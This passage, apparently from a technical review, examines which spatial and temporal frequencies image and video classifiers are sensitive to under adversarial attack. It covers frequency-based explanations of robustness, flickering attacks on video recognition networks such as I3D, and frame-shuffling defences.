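The differences between datasets remained when Maiya and colleagues trained models on shrunken ImageNet and TinyImageNet images to control for image size. Size could matter because a CIFAR-10 image is only 32 pixels wide, and shrinking a large photograph to that width moves detail from the middle of its spectrum to near the top. The differences also remained when they repeated the measurements with VGG-16, an older convolutional network.

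Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) support the same conclusion in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*. They trained one ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and another on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers that are also 32 pixels wide. The CIFAR-10 model was most sensitive to high frequencies and the SVHN model to low ones.

They measured sensitivity as the share of the loss gradient's energy in each frequency band. They proved that the Fourier transform of the gradient with respect to pixels is the gradient with respect to Fourier coefficients, so the measure shows how strongly the loss responds to a small change at each frequency. In the linear case described earlier, this share is p_B, which determines where an unrestricted L2 attack puts its energy. The spectra of PGD perturbations closely resembled the measured sensitivities.

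Krishnamachari and colleagues also changed the sensitivity directly by penalizing gradient energy outside a chosen frequency band during training. PGD perturbations then moved into that band, even though the dataset was the same. The frequencies to which a model is vulnerable therefore depend on its training objective as well as its dataset.

### Fine detail that predicts the label

A dataset could make classifiers vulnerable to high-frequency perturbations partly because its fine detail helps to identify the objects. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, proposed that networks learn such detail because it improves accuracy, even where people cannot see it. They split CIFAR-10 images into a low-frequency and a high-frequency part. For some images, a ResNet-18 misclassified the low-frequency part, which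 looks almost identical to the original, but correctly classified the high-frequency part, in which a person can barely make anything out.

If a model depends on the fine detail in an image like this, an attacker whose budget is large enough to remove that detail can fool the model by doing so. The model therefore cannot be both accurate and robust to such an attacker on that image. This argument establishes a conflict for particular images and has little bearing on attacks with smaller budgets.

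It is harder to establish how much useful information the high frequencies contain. Wang, Wu and colleagues trained models on either the low-frequency or the high-frequency part of images, then tested them on complete images. The low-frequency models reached 62% to 77% accuracy, depending on where the frequencies were split. The high-frequency models fitted at least 93% of their training images but scored only 9% to 20% in the test, where guessing would give 10%. The researchers took this to mean that low-frequency patterns generalise better. But the complete images also contained low frequencies, which the high-frequency models had not been trained on, so their low scores may be due to this mismatch.

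Penalising a model's sensitivity avoids this problem because the images stay complete. When Krishnamachari and colleagues penalised sensitivity to middle and high frequencies, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 94.9% to 87.1%. On a 25-class subset of ImageNet, it fell only from 84.6% to 84.4%. This supports the idea that fine detail is useful for classifying CIFAR-10 images, and fits the difference between datasets that Maiya and colleagues found.

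### Small filters and shared weights

Architecture might still determine whether a network can use high-frequency detail. In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) attribute high-frequency perturbations partly to the small filters of convolutional networks. Many settings of a large network's weights can fit the same training data, and the architecture affects which one training reaches.

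Their argument uses the Fourier uncertainty principle, by which a filter confined to a few pixels cannot also be confined to a narrow range of frequencies, because a filter must span many cycles of a wave to respond to just one frequency. For linear convolutional networks, they proved that concentrating each filter in space shifts more of the whole network's response towards high frequencies. They then trained networks with filters from 3 to 32 pixels wide on greyscale CIFAR-10, and the smaller filters had a larger share of high-frequency energy.

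A comparison of four architectures separated the effect of filter size from that of weight sharing. Ordinary convolution applies the same small filter at every position, while a locally connected network uses small filters with different weights at each position. A full-width convolution uses filters as wide as the image, and a fully connected network has neither small filters nor shared weights. Perturbations against the ordinary convolutional networks had the most high-frequency energy, especially when the networks were deeper. Those against the locally connected networks had much less, so small filters alone do not explain the high-frequency energy.

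The researchers tested this further by hiding an artificial clue to the correct class in one frequency band of every training and test image. All the networks reached nearly 100% accuracy when the clue was at low frequencies. When it was at high frequencies, a linear convolutional network with three hidden layers reached 98.5%, compared with 54.7% for the locally connected version, 41.2% for the fully connected one and 41.0% for full-width convolution. These linear networks scored 35% to 41% without the clue. This is good evidence that architecture caused the differences, because the researchers knew where the useful information was and changed only the architecture.

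However, the effect of small filters depends on the data. The four architectures had similar perturbation spectra on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little useful high-frequency detail. This is consistent with the uncertainty principle, which requires a small filter to have a broad spectrum but doesn't require it to favour high frequencies. For example, a filter that averages three neighbouring pixels favours low frequencies. Small shared filters make fine detail easy to use, and networks learn to use it when it helps classification.

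Removing convolution shifts adversarial perturbations toward lower frequencies but does not stop attacks from succeeding. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and found that attacks on them had more low-frequency energy than attacks on a ResNet-18 of similar accuracy. Transformers normally use the same weights to turn each image patch into a token, which amounts to a convolution. Giving each patch its own weights moved the perturbations to even lower frequencies. Attacks still succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for every transformer tested.

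The architectural effect may not carry over to larger models. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that a transformer trained on ImageNet was sensitive to middle and high frequencies, while InceptionV3, a convolutional network, was more sensitive to low ones. The two models differ in several ways, so the comparison does not disprove the effect of small filters. But it shows that whether a model is convolutional or a transformer does not reliably predict which frequencies it is sensitive to.

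### Adversarial training and weight decay

Adversarial training can change a classifier's sensitivity whatever its architecture, but the effect depends on the frequencies used in training. For each dataset, Maiya and colleagues trained 64 models, each against perturbations at one of 64 frequencies, and attacked every model at all 64. Models resisted attacks at the frequency they were trained on. Those trained at middle or high frequencies also resisted attacks at a fairly broad range of other frequencies, more so than those trained at low frequencies.

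They then mixed low-frequency and high-frequency perturbations in varying proportions during training. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, a larger low-frequency share made models more robust but less accurate on clean images. On ImageNet, however, robustness fell steeply when that share reached 90%. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then also fell steeply, because the training included too little perturbation at the high frequencies that matter on that dataset. A model therefore gains most from training against the frequencies where it is weak, which are not always the low ones.

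Ordinary regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, may also affect frequency sensitivity. L2 regularisation, or weight decay, penalises the sum of a network's squared weights. *Frequency Regularization* (Lu, 2025) measured the high-frequency energy in the first-layer filters of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with and without L2 regularisation. The energy grew to 5.5 times its initial value without it and to 2.4 times with it, so the increase was 3.2 times smaller with regularisation.

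Lu interprets L2 regularisation as a low-pass filter, but the measure does not establish this. It compares high-frequency energy with its starting value rather than with low-frequency energy, so shrinking all the weights equally would also lower it. A separate experiment gives better evidence that the effect depends on frequency. A small network learned the sum of a slow, a medium and a fast wave, and moderate L2 regularisation reduced how much of each it captured by 3%, 43% and 34% respectively. The loss was smallest for the slow wave but did not rise steadily with frequency.

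L2 regularisation raised accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 92.0% to 94.5%. The regularised model was also more than six percentage points more accurate on low-resolution images, which lack fine detail. Under Gaussian noise, which has energy at all frequencies, its accuracy fell faster than the unregularised model's. Lu suggests that it had become too specialised in low frequencies and had lost other features it could have used instead. But a model that ignored high frequencies should also have ignored much of the noise, so ignoring them does not by itself explain the result. The experiments included no adversarial attacks.

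### Does reliance on low frequencies make a model robust?

Relying on low frequencies does not guarantee that a model is robust. Maiya and colleagues found that normally trained TinyImageNet and ImageNet models depended mainly on low frequencies, and attacks fool those models easily. Adversarially trained models also often rely on low frequencies, and some researchers have inferred that this makes them robust. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020) argued this in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, using CIFAR-10. They deleted one frequency at a time from an image and recorded how much the score for its class changed. Low frequencies accounted for more of the change in adversarially trained models than in a normally trained one.

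Wang, Yang and colleagues' theoretical argument is also weak. They proved that the sum of absolute pixel changes is at least as large as the change in the zero-frequency coefficient, and inferred that low-frequency attacks must distort an image more. But the same inequality holds for every Fourier coefficient, because each is a sum of pixel values multiplied by numbers of magnitude 1, so the inequality gives no reason to expect low-frequency attacks to need larger distortions.

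Forcing a model to rely less on high frequencies is a better test of the claim. Wang, Wu and colleagues noticed that adversarially trained networks have smoother first-layer filters, so they smoothed the filters of a normally trained network without retraining it. This made the network only slightly more robust. Its accuracy under PGD at about 8/255 rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, compared with 40.3% for an adversarially trained model, while its accuracy on clean images fell from 85.6% to 63.1%.

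The claim has more support in image-forgery detection, where *Frequency Bias Matters* (2025) reports that two detectors became more robust when they relied less on high-frequency differences between real and forged images. These differences can be specific to the forgeries in the training set, so relying less on them may help for reasons that do not apply to object recognition.

Networks trained to resemble the brain are more robust than ordinary ones. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, hypothesised that part of this benefit comes from a preference for low frequencies inherited from neural data. Another candidate was the narrow middle band of frequencies that people use to recognise objects. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*,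 found this band by adding noise at different frequencies to photographs and measuring when 14 people could no longer name the objects. The band is one octave wide, so its highest frequency is twice its lowest.

The 76 networks tested used bands two to four times as wide as the human one. Among the adversarially trained networks, the width, centre and peak sensitivity of the band together explained 66% of the variation in robustness. But adversarial training made the band even wider, and so less like the human one. The correlation did not show whether the band itself affected robustness.

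In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested both candidates. They began with seven "neurally guided" networks, each trained to classify images while matching brain-scan responses from one of seven areas of the human visual system. Networks guided by later areas were more robust. For comparison, they used an unguided baseline and three controls trained on random signals or on brain responses to the wrong images.

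The researchers measured each network's reliance on a frequency band by the share of the energy of successful PGD perturbations (ε = 4/255) that fell in that band. They used octave bands, measured in cycles per image, but merged the lowest frequencies into one band below 3.5 cycles. They then correlated the change in reliance on each band from the baseline with the gain in robustness. The table gives their reported rank correlations and the results of their later attempts to increase reliance on two of the bands.

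| Band (cycles per image) | Correlation with robustness | Effect of biasing training towards the band |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | +0.87 | Little change or a modest gain |
| 7–14 | −0.67 | No experiment |
| 28–56, the human band | +0.98 | Lower robustness |
| 56–112 | −0.81 | No experiment |

The correlations are strong, but they come from only ten networks, and a larger share in one band means a smaller share in the others. Anything else that changes from earlier to later visual areas would also correlate with robustness.

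Shao and colleagues phase-scrambled 30% or 50% of the training images to bias networks towards a chosen frequency band. The phase of a Fourier coefficient sets the position of its wave's crests, so randomising phases destroys edges and shapes while preserving the energy at every frequency. They scrambled only the phases outside the chosen band. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 50 ImageNet classes, with five runs per condition, and attacked them at budgets from 1/255 to 7/255. The spectra of the attacks confirmed that the networks had shifted their reliance to the intended bands.

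Networks biased towards the human band were less robust than the baseline, and a stronger bias made them even less robust. Combining this bias with one towards frequencies below 3.5 cycles also reduced robustness, although it produced a frequency profile more like that of the guided networks. Scrambling only the human band reduced robustness, but by less than scrambling only the lowest frequencies. The human band is therefore unlikely to be the source of the guided networks' advantage, despite its correlation of 0.98.

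The low-frequency bias helped somewhat. The researchers tried three versions, two of which also preserved part of the human band. For a direct comparison, they retrained two of these models using nearly the same procedure as for the guided networks. The model biased towards frequencies below 3.5 cycles shifted its reliance about twice as far as the guided networks, but was no more robust than any of them. The other model, trained with a mixture of wider low-frequency bands, shifted up to four times as far and only matched the network guided by one late visual area in robustness.

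If reliance on low frequencies were the main cause of robustness, these much larger shifts should have made the networks at least as robust. The biased networks' representations also became little or no more similar to the brain's. Shao and colleagues conclude that a low-frequency preference is mostly a by-product of learning more brain-like representations. They suggest that robustness may depend instead on how clearly a network separates categories, but they did not test this by changing that separation directly.

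The study is limited because it altered the training images, whereas the brain's frequency preferences may arise from its structure. Li and colleagues had reported better robustness after adding a fixed low-pass filter to a network. But Shao and colleagues note that such a filter also changes the gradients that a white-box attack uses, so the attack may fail because those gradients guide its search poorly.

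Evidence from generative models also suggests that relying on low frequencies is not enough to make a classifier strongly robust. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* examines a simple classifier built on the features of a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. Like adversarially trained models, this classifier had low sensitivity to high frequencies. It resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary classifier but still needed adversarial training to be competitive against larger ones.

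### From spatial to temporal frequency

All these experiments used still images, and some of the explanations extend to video more readily than others. The argument about predictive detail applies in principle. If rapid changes between frames help to identify an action, training should make a video classifier sensitive to high temporal frequencies. If a single frame is enough, using those frequencies would barely improve accuracy, just as using fine detail barely helped networks trained on MNIST. Sensitivity to temporal frequencies should therefore vary with the training dataset, as sensitivity to spatial frequencies does in image classifiers.

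The uncertainty principle applies to frames as well as pixels, and 3D convolutional networks reuse short filters along the time axis. The size of the effect should depend on the filter's length relative to the clip. A filter that spans three frames covers most of the four-frame input to SlowFast's Slow pathway, but less than a tenth of the 32-frame input to its Fast pathway. If the image results also hold for video, the Fast pathway should have the stronger bias towards high temporal frequencies. However, the theorem by Ortega Caro and colleagues covers only linear networks, and their experiments did not include motion.

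There is less reason to expect the results on regularisation and brain guidance to hold for video, because Lu examined the spatial filters of one small-image classifier, and Shao and colleagues used brain responses to photographs. A preference for slow changes over time might affect a video model's robustness quite differently from a preference for broad shapes. This possible difference matters for defences, including a method that scrambles high-frequency detail while training video classifiers.

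Frame sampling is another, independent cause of temporal sensitivity, through the aliasing described earlier, and it also complicates measurement. The gradient measure of Krishnamachari and colleagues extends mathematically to three dimensions, but if a classifier uses only every second frame, its gradient over the full video file is zero on the skipped frames. The measure would then show equal sensitivity to the fastest flicker and to no flicker, even in a model with no preference for fast changes. Measuring the gradient only on the sampled frames would remove this effect.

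## Changing only the colour and brightness of whole frames

The low-frequency attacks on image classifiers removed fine texture from the perturbation but left broad blotches in it. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, Roi Pony, Itay Naeh and Shie Mannor removed all spatial detail from the perturbation. Their attack adds the same RGB offset to every pixel in a frame, making the whole frame slightly brighter, darker or differently tinted. The offset changes from frame to frame, which viewers see as flicker if they notice it.

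The flickering attack's main target, the 3D convolutional network I3D, takes 90 frames of 224 by 224 pixels. An unrestricted perturbation of such a clip has about 13.5 million free values, while a flickering perturbation has 270, three for each frame. Within each frame, all of the flickering perturbation's energy is at zero spatial frequency. The heat maps of Yin and colleagues showed that normally trained image classifiers make the fewest errors when perturbed close to that frequency. If the attack works, it must work through large-scale colour, timing, or both.

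### Thickness, roughness and the smoothness penalty

Pony and colleagues describe a perturbation by two averages. Let δ_c(n) be the offset of colour channel c in frame n, and T the number of frames. Then

$$\text{thickness} = \frac{1}{3T}\sum_{c}\sum_{n}|\delta_c(n)|, \qquad \text{roughness} = \frac{1}{3T}\sum_{c}\sum_{n}|\delta_c(n)-\delta_c(n-1)|.$$

Thickness is the average size of the offset, and roughness is the average size of its jump from one frame to the next, counting the last frame as the neighbour of the first. Both are percentages of the full pixel range. Roughness divided by thickness is a crude measure of how fast the offset changes. This ratio is 0 for a constant tint, 2 for an offset that reverses its sign at every frame, and about 1.4 for independent random values from a bell curve.

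The attack searches for offsets that fool the model while keeping two penalties low. These penalties use squares instead of absolute values. One is the mean squared offset, which treats all temporal frequencies alike. The other, the roughness penalty, adds the squared first differences to the squared second differences:

$$D_2 = \frac{1}{3T}\sum_{c}\sum_{n}\Big[\big(\delta_c(n)-\delta_c(n-1)\big)^2 + \big(\delta_c(n+1)-2\delta_c(n)+\delta_c(n-1)\big)^2\Big].$$

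The second difference is large at a spike, where the offset jumps up and straight back down.

To see how this penalty depends on frequency, take a wave that completes k cycles in T frames, and write θ = 2πk/T. As shown earlier, subtracting the previous frame multiplies the wave's coefficient by a factor with squared size 4 sin²(πk/T). The second difference multiplies it by

$$e^{i\theta} - 2 + e^{-i\theta} = 2\cos\theta - 2 = -4\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\pi k}{T}\right),$$

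and the square of that is 16 sin⁴(πk/T). With Δ_c(k) for the Fourier coefficients of δ_c, Parseval's identity gives

$$D_2 = \frac{1}{3T^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{k} w_k\,|\Delta_c(k)|^2, \qquad w_k = 4\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\pi k}{T}\right) + 16\sin^4\!\left(\frac{\pi k}{T}\right).$$

The weight is 0.0049 for one slow cycle in 90 frames and 4 + 16 = 20 for alternation at every frame, about 4,000 times as much for the same energy. At 25 frames per second, the slow cycle takes 3.6 seconds and the fast one repeats 12.5 times a second. The formula is exact because the differences wrap around from the last frame to the first. The first version of *Patternless Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Networks* (Naeh, Pony and Mannor, 2020) left out the wrap-around, so a jump between the two ends of the pattern was not penalised.

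In most of the experiments, the preference for slow change was much weaker than 4,000 to one. In *Supplementary Material for the Paper*, Pony, Naeh and Mannor give the two penalties equal weight unless they state otherwise. The combined weight is then proportional to 1 + w_k, which ranges from about 1 for the slow wave to 21 for the alternating one.

The penalties reflect what the researchers expected viewers to notice, but they also shape the perturbation's spectrum. If the loss changed linearly with the offsets, each Fourier coefficient of the best perturbation would be proportional to the gradient's coefficient divided by the penalties' combined weight at that frequency. Slow components in a finished pattern may therefore come from the penalties as much as from the model.

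### Attacks on single videos

Pony and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each of hundreds of clips, chosen at random from those the model had classified correctly in Kinetics-400, a dataset of 400 human actions. The attack fooled I3D on every clip, with an average thickness of 1.0% and roughness of 0.83%. A thickness of 1% means an average change of about 2.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, though some offsets are larger. Against R(2+1)D, a network that splits each 3D kernel into a spatial and a temporal part, the attack succeeded on 93% of clips at a thickness of 2.4%.

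The flickering attack's loss falls to zero once a wrong class leads the correct one by a small margin, and from then on the search only makes the perturbation less visible. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2024), in *Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models*, measured the probability four other models gave the wrong class when attacked. The average ranged from 0.06 to 0.39 under the flickering attack, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 under PGD.

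Pony and colleagues attacked the same clip twice, penalising only thickness in one attack and only roughness in the other, to show the trade-off between them. They chose a clip of someone juggling because it was hard to attack. Their supplement gives a second pair of perturbations.

| Example | Penalty used | Thickness | Roughness | Roughness ÷ thickness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juggling clip | Thickness only | 2.97% | 4.84% | 1.63 |
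| Juggling clip | Roughness only | 7.45% | 2.20% | 0.30 |
| Second example | Thickness only | 0.87% | 1.24% | 1.43 |
| Second example | Roughness only | 1.66% | 0.60% | 0.36 |

All four perturbations fooled I3D. On the juggling clip, the smoother perturbation was two and a half times as thick as the other, yet Pony and colleagues found it less noticeable. The maximum or average change in a pixel is therefore a poor guide to what people see in a video, as it was for blotches and grain in still images. But this was the researchers' own judgement of one clip, and a less noticeable perturbation may still be noticeable. In *Just One Moment*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people original and altered videos one after the other, for three seconds each, and asked whether they saw a difference. The participants easily detected the flickering attack. Seeing the original probably helped,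 since someone shown only the altered video might attribute the flicker to the lighting.

The table also gives some information about which temporal frequencies I3D is sensitive to. The thickness penalty does not favour any frequency, so the patterns made with it alone are the better guide to the model's sensitivity. Their ratios of 1.43 and 1.63 are consistent with energy spread about evenly over the temporal spectrum or leaning somewhat towards fast flicker. The smoother patterns also succeeded, so the attack did not need very fast flicker on these clips, although slower change required a thicker perturbation.

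A constant tint may not have been enough to fool I3D on the juggling clip. Such a tint has zero roughness, so an attack that penalises only roughness could make it as strong as the pixel range allows without penalty. If a constant tint had worked, the search could in principle have reduced roughness to zero, but it ended at 2.20%. This suggests that some change over time was necessary, though a search of this kind can miss solutions. Testing the best constant tint directly would show whether it was.

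### One pattern for every video

A universal flickering pattern is harder to find because the same 270 numbers must work on every clip. Pony and colleagues computed one from about 20,000 videos and tested it on 5,000 others. With each offset capped at 20% of the pixel range, it fooled I3D on 93.0% of the test videos. That cap is 51 on the 0 to 255 scale, more than six times the usual budget of 8. The pattern's thickness was 15.5%, so most of its offsets were large.

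Flicker this strong would cause errors even without optimisation, so the researchers compared the 93% with several baselines. One drew each offset at random between the pattern's lowest and highest values. Another shuffled the pattern's own values. They ran the same tests on R(2+1)D and two related networks: R3D, which uses 3D kernels throughout, and MC3, which uses them only in its early layers. These three networks take 16 frames, so their patterns have only 48 numbers. The table shows the share of videos fooled at the 20% cap.

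| Attacked model | Its own pattern | Patterns made for the other 16-frame models | Its own pattern, shuffled | Uniform random flicker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 93.0% | Not tested | 42.0% | 32.1% |
| R3D | 90.3% | 70.4% and 74.6% | 57.6% | 37.1% |
| R(2+1)D | 79.0% | 55.8% and 58.5% | 39.0% | 22.2% |
| MC3 | 77.1% | 59.2% and 60.7% | 47.1% | 30.0% |

Uniform random flicker is a weak control. If the optimised pattern's extremes lie at the cap, random values between them have an average size of only 10%, compared with 15.5% for the optimised pattern. A third control set each entry at random to one of the two extreme values. It fooled I3D on 48.0% of videos, slightly more than the shuffled pattern did, presumably because all its offsets were as large as possible.

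The shuffled pattern is the most informative control because it has exactly the same values as the optimised pattern. Its success rate against I3D was less than half that of the optimised pattern. Arranging the values well increased the success rate more than doubling the cap did. On all four models, an optimised pattern capped at 10% fooled more videos than a shuffled one capped at 20% (58.4% versus 42.0% for I3D).

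The shuffle moved values between colour channels as well as between frames, so some of the lost success may be due to changed colours rather than temporal order. For example, a grey flash, which has equal offsets in red, green and blue, would become three unrelated tints in three different frames. Shuffling whole frames, with each frame's three offsets kept together, would isolate the effect of order.

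The control is also relevant to the hypothesis that attacks succeed by making neighbouring frames dissimilar. The universal pattern for I3D had a roughness of 15.7%, about the same as its thickness. When values average zero, two picked at random differ on average by at least the values' average size. So if the pattern's positive and negative offsets roughly balanced, shuffling it would have left the average jump between frames about as large as before, or larger. Yet the success rate fell by more than half. Large pixel differences between neighbouring frames are then not enough to explain the attack, although dissimilarity in a model's features may still matter.

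An explanation based on temporal frequency fits the result more easily, since shuffling tends to spread a pattern's energy evenly over the temporal spectrum, removing any concentration in bands where the model is sensitive. But shuffling also destroys every other feature of the order. Playing the pattern backwards would be a better test because it would preserve the energy at each temporal frequency and the size of every jump. A large drop in success would then have to come from something else, such as the direction of the changes.

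### Timing and transfer

Pony and colleagues also trained a universal pattern to work from any starting frame of the video. It fooled I3D on 83.1% of videos, with a thickness of 18.0% and a roughness of 14.0%. Starting a repeating pattern at a different point changes neither its temporal spectrum nor the jumps between its frames.

A universal pattern has to work on thousands of different videos, so even a synchronised one cannot be matched to the events in each video, only to how the network handles frames, such as which positions a layer samples. The 83.1% result shows that an attack can be strong without that alignment, though it needs somewhat larger offsets and succeeds less often.

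In an example for a single video, Naeh and colleagues found that the unsynchronised attack also produced a pattern that repeated every eight frames. Apart from a constant tint, a pattern that repeats exactly every eight frames can contain only waves with periods of 8, 4, 2⅔ and 2 frames. The search therefore produced fairly fast flicker, even though the penalty favoured slow drift. I3D's layers reduce the frame rate by a factor of eight, which may explain the period, but the researchers did not test this. Against single videos, unsynchronised patterns still succeeded every time, with an average thickness of 3.3% instead of 1.0%.

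The transfer results show that part of what an optimised pattern exploits is common to several models. A pattern made for R(2+1)D fooled R3D on 74.6% of videos, against 90.3% for R3D's own pattern and 57.6% for the shuffled version. Across all six pairings, transferred patterns kept roughly 40% to 50% of the advantage of a model's own pattern over its shuffled version. However, the three networks are similar, with the same 18-layer design and training dataset. Pony and colleagues could not test transfer to or from I3D because it takes inputs of a different size.

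*NetFlick* (Chang, Sheybani and colleagues, 2023) later attacked I3D, SlowFast and a third network, TPN, on a dataset of hand gestures, and included I3D in its transfer tests. It used the same kind of uniform offset and the same two penalties, but the videos passed through a neural compression system before classification. Universal patterns computed with one classifier fooled another on 83% to 86% of videos, and perturbations made for individual videos succeeded on 96% to 98%. These figures do not cleanly measure the classifiers' sensitivity to flicker, because the attack was also designed to make the compressor distort the video, and the success rates may include some of the roughly 10% of videos that the classifiers got wrong without any attack.

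Pony and colleagues also demonstrated the effect with real room lighting, without giving a success rate, and the universal version was visible to observers.

### Attacks without high spatial frequencies

One successful attack without high spatial frequencies is enough to refute the claim that adversarial attacks need them. At 15.5% thickness, the universal perturbation would push many bright pixels past white or dark ones past black. The researchers clip these values to the valid range, so the remaining change follows the outlines of the picture's bright and dark areas. The universal perturbation therefore has some spatial detail in practice. The single-video results are the best evidence against the claim because, at 1% thickness, far fewer pixels reach the limits.

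The weakness extends beyond 3D convolutional networks. Mumcu and Yilmaz produced misclassified flickering versions of at least 1,500 Kinetics videos for each of four models, one of which, MViT, is a transformer. They also tested a detector that rebuilds frames from estimated motion and checks whether the model's predictions stay the same. It scored 0.54 for one model and between 0.25 and 0.34 for the other three, compared with 0.5 for guessing. For those three, it rated the attacked videos as more consistent than the clean ones. Mumcu and Yilmaz say flicker is hard to detect because the models have low confidence in their wrong answers.

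Perturbations with zero spatial frequency can fool a video model, but they seem to be less effective than perturbations with spatial detail. The universal image perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues changed more than three-quarters of labels with changes limited to 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. With a limit of about 13, the universal flickering pattern fooled I3D on only 26.2% of videos. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ.

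Defences designed for grainy perturbations also do much less against flicker. Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, tested a method that removes noise from attacked images on four video classifiers. Denoising raised accuracy by 49 to 73 percentage points against I-FGSM, which can use every spatial frequency, but by only 8 to 20 points against flicker. Accuracy before denoising was higher under flicker, at 29% to 37%, which left less room for improvement but does not fully account for the difference. Denoising removes detail that does not belong in the picture, and a uniform tint adds no detail. Shuffling the video's frames raised accuracy under flicker to between 71% and 83%.

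## Shuffling frames to test the timing of a perturbation

Reordering a video's frames can undo an attack only if it disrupts the perturbation more than it disrupts recognition of the action. Hwang and colleagues measured both effects in *Temporal Shuffling*. They drew 4,000 videos at random from Kinetics-400 and kept the 1,900 that four models all classified correctly, so accuracy on the unaltered videos is 100%, and these videos are probably easier than the rest of the dataset. Three of the models, I3D, SlowFast and ir-CSN (a 3D network with simplified kernels), took 32 frames as input. The fourth, X3D (a compact 3D network), took 16.

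### Recognition without motion

To remove all motion, the researchers replaced every frame of a video with a copy of one frame, trying each frame in turn. The models still classified 62% to 69% of these frozen videos correctly. The researchers also shuffled the frames at random within chunks of N consecutive frames, so a larger N caused more disorder. Accuracy fell as N grew, but even when they shuffled the whole clip, it was higher than for frozen videos. Shuffling the rows of pixels within each frame in the same way reduced accuracy much more.

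How much a still frame reveals depends on the action. The models always recognised a video of someone riding a horse on a farm, however the researchers shuffled its frames. They were less reliable on a video of someone getting a tattoo, where the tattoo machine was visible but the background was uninformative. They did worst on a video of someone eating chips, which showed little more than a hand and a wooden wall.

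Hwang and colleagues controlled these cues in a toy experiment. They made eight-frame videos of a simple shape moving across a patterned background, with eight shapes, eight backgrounds and eight directions of motion. In one dataset all three features identified the class, in another only the shape and direction did, and in the third only the direction did. They trained a small 3D network on each dataset. Shuffling all eight frames lowered accuracy most on the direction-only dataset, to 28.7%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

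The researchers attribute the remaining accuracy to short runs of frames that stay in order by chance. In the order 2, 3, 4, 1, 5, for example, a kernel that spans three frames still covers 2, 3 and 4 in sequence. On the Kinetics videos, accuracy was higher for shuffles that left more such runs. But the toy result could have a simpler explanation, because unordered frames still show the line along which the shape moved. That leaves only two opposite directions to choose between, so a model that ignored order completely could in principle reach 50%.

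Transformers also rely on static content. Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025), in *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, tested TimeSformer, a video transformer, on 32 Kinetics classes for which frame order matters to people. Researchers identify such *temporal* classes by asking people to name the action in shuffled videos, a method that *Only Time Can Tell* (2019) describes. Even on these classes, TimeSformer kept 77% of its accuracy when the people were edited out and only the background remained.

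The effect of shuffling also depends on the training data. In *VidConv* (2022), shuffling lowered the accuracy of two video models on Kinetics-400 by about 3% and barely changed that of two others, but it did more harm on Something-Something V2, where labels depend more on motion. In *ORDO* (2026), shuffling or reversing the frames lowered the scores of base video-language models by about nine percentage points and those of models trained on frame order by 24 to 30.

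### Static and time-varying perturbations

Hwang and colleagues then attacked the videos with 30 steps of I-FGSM at ε = 4/255. The ordinary attack optimises a different perturbation for every frame simultaneously. They compared it with a static attack, which adds one pattern to every frame, and with a frame-by-frame attack, which computes each frame's perturbation as if the other frames were clean and then combines them. The table shows the accuracy under each attack.

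| Perturbation | I3D | SlowFast | ir-CSN | X3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary I-FGSM | 0.3% | 2.3% | 8.3% | 1.8% |
| Computed frame by frame | 1.0% | 5.7% | 11.8% | 2.4% |
| Identical in every frame | 17.9% | 27.5% | 26.6% | 8.3% |

Since accuracy was 100% before the attack, the static perturbations fooled the models on 72.5% to 91.7% of videos. That is about three-quarters of the ordinary attack's success rate on SlowFast and a larger share on the other models. Variation over time therefore strengthens an attack, but most of the success at this budget is possible without it. Since a static pattern leaves the differences between frames unchanged, an attack can fool these models without adding flicker or making the pixels of neighbouring frames less similar.

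The comparison slightly understates what static perturbations can do. Pixel values must stay within the valid range in every frame, so a static pattern cannot brighten a pixel that is fully white in even one frame, while the ordinary attack can still brighten it in the other frames.

A linear approximation shows what an attacker gives up by using a static pattern. For a single pixel value, let g_t be the gradient of the loss in frame t. With a limit of ε, the largest increases in the loss are

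$$\text{varying: } \varepsilon\sum_{t}|g_t|, \qquad \text{static: } \varepsilon\,\Big|\sum_{t}g_t\Big|.$$

A static pattern is as effective as one that varies between frames if the gradient has the same sign in every frame. If the gradients were random and unrelated from frame to frame, a static pattern over 32 frames would be only about 1/√32, or 18%, as effective, and the attacker would need between five and six times the budget. The ordinary attack fooled the four models on nearly every video, so the measured accuracies cannot show where the models lie between these extremes, but tests at smaller budgets could.

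The ordinary attack can adjust 16 or 32 times as many values as a static pattern, and it can fit each perturbation to the content of its frame. A model that classified every frame separately and averaged the scores would therefore also be more vulnerable to the ordinary attack than to a static pattern, so the attack's advantage does not by itself show that timing matters.

The frame-by-frame attack is also weak evidence about timing, because the gradient for each frame already depends on where that frame sits in the clip. If the loss were linear, attacking the frames separately would produce exactly the same perturbation as attacking them together. The small difference in success between the two attacks in the table therefore measures how much the perturbations in different frames interact. Hwang and colleagues instead describe the frame-by-frame attack as ignoring the temporal dimension,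 and take its slightly lower success as a sign that temporal patterns matter.

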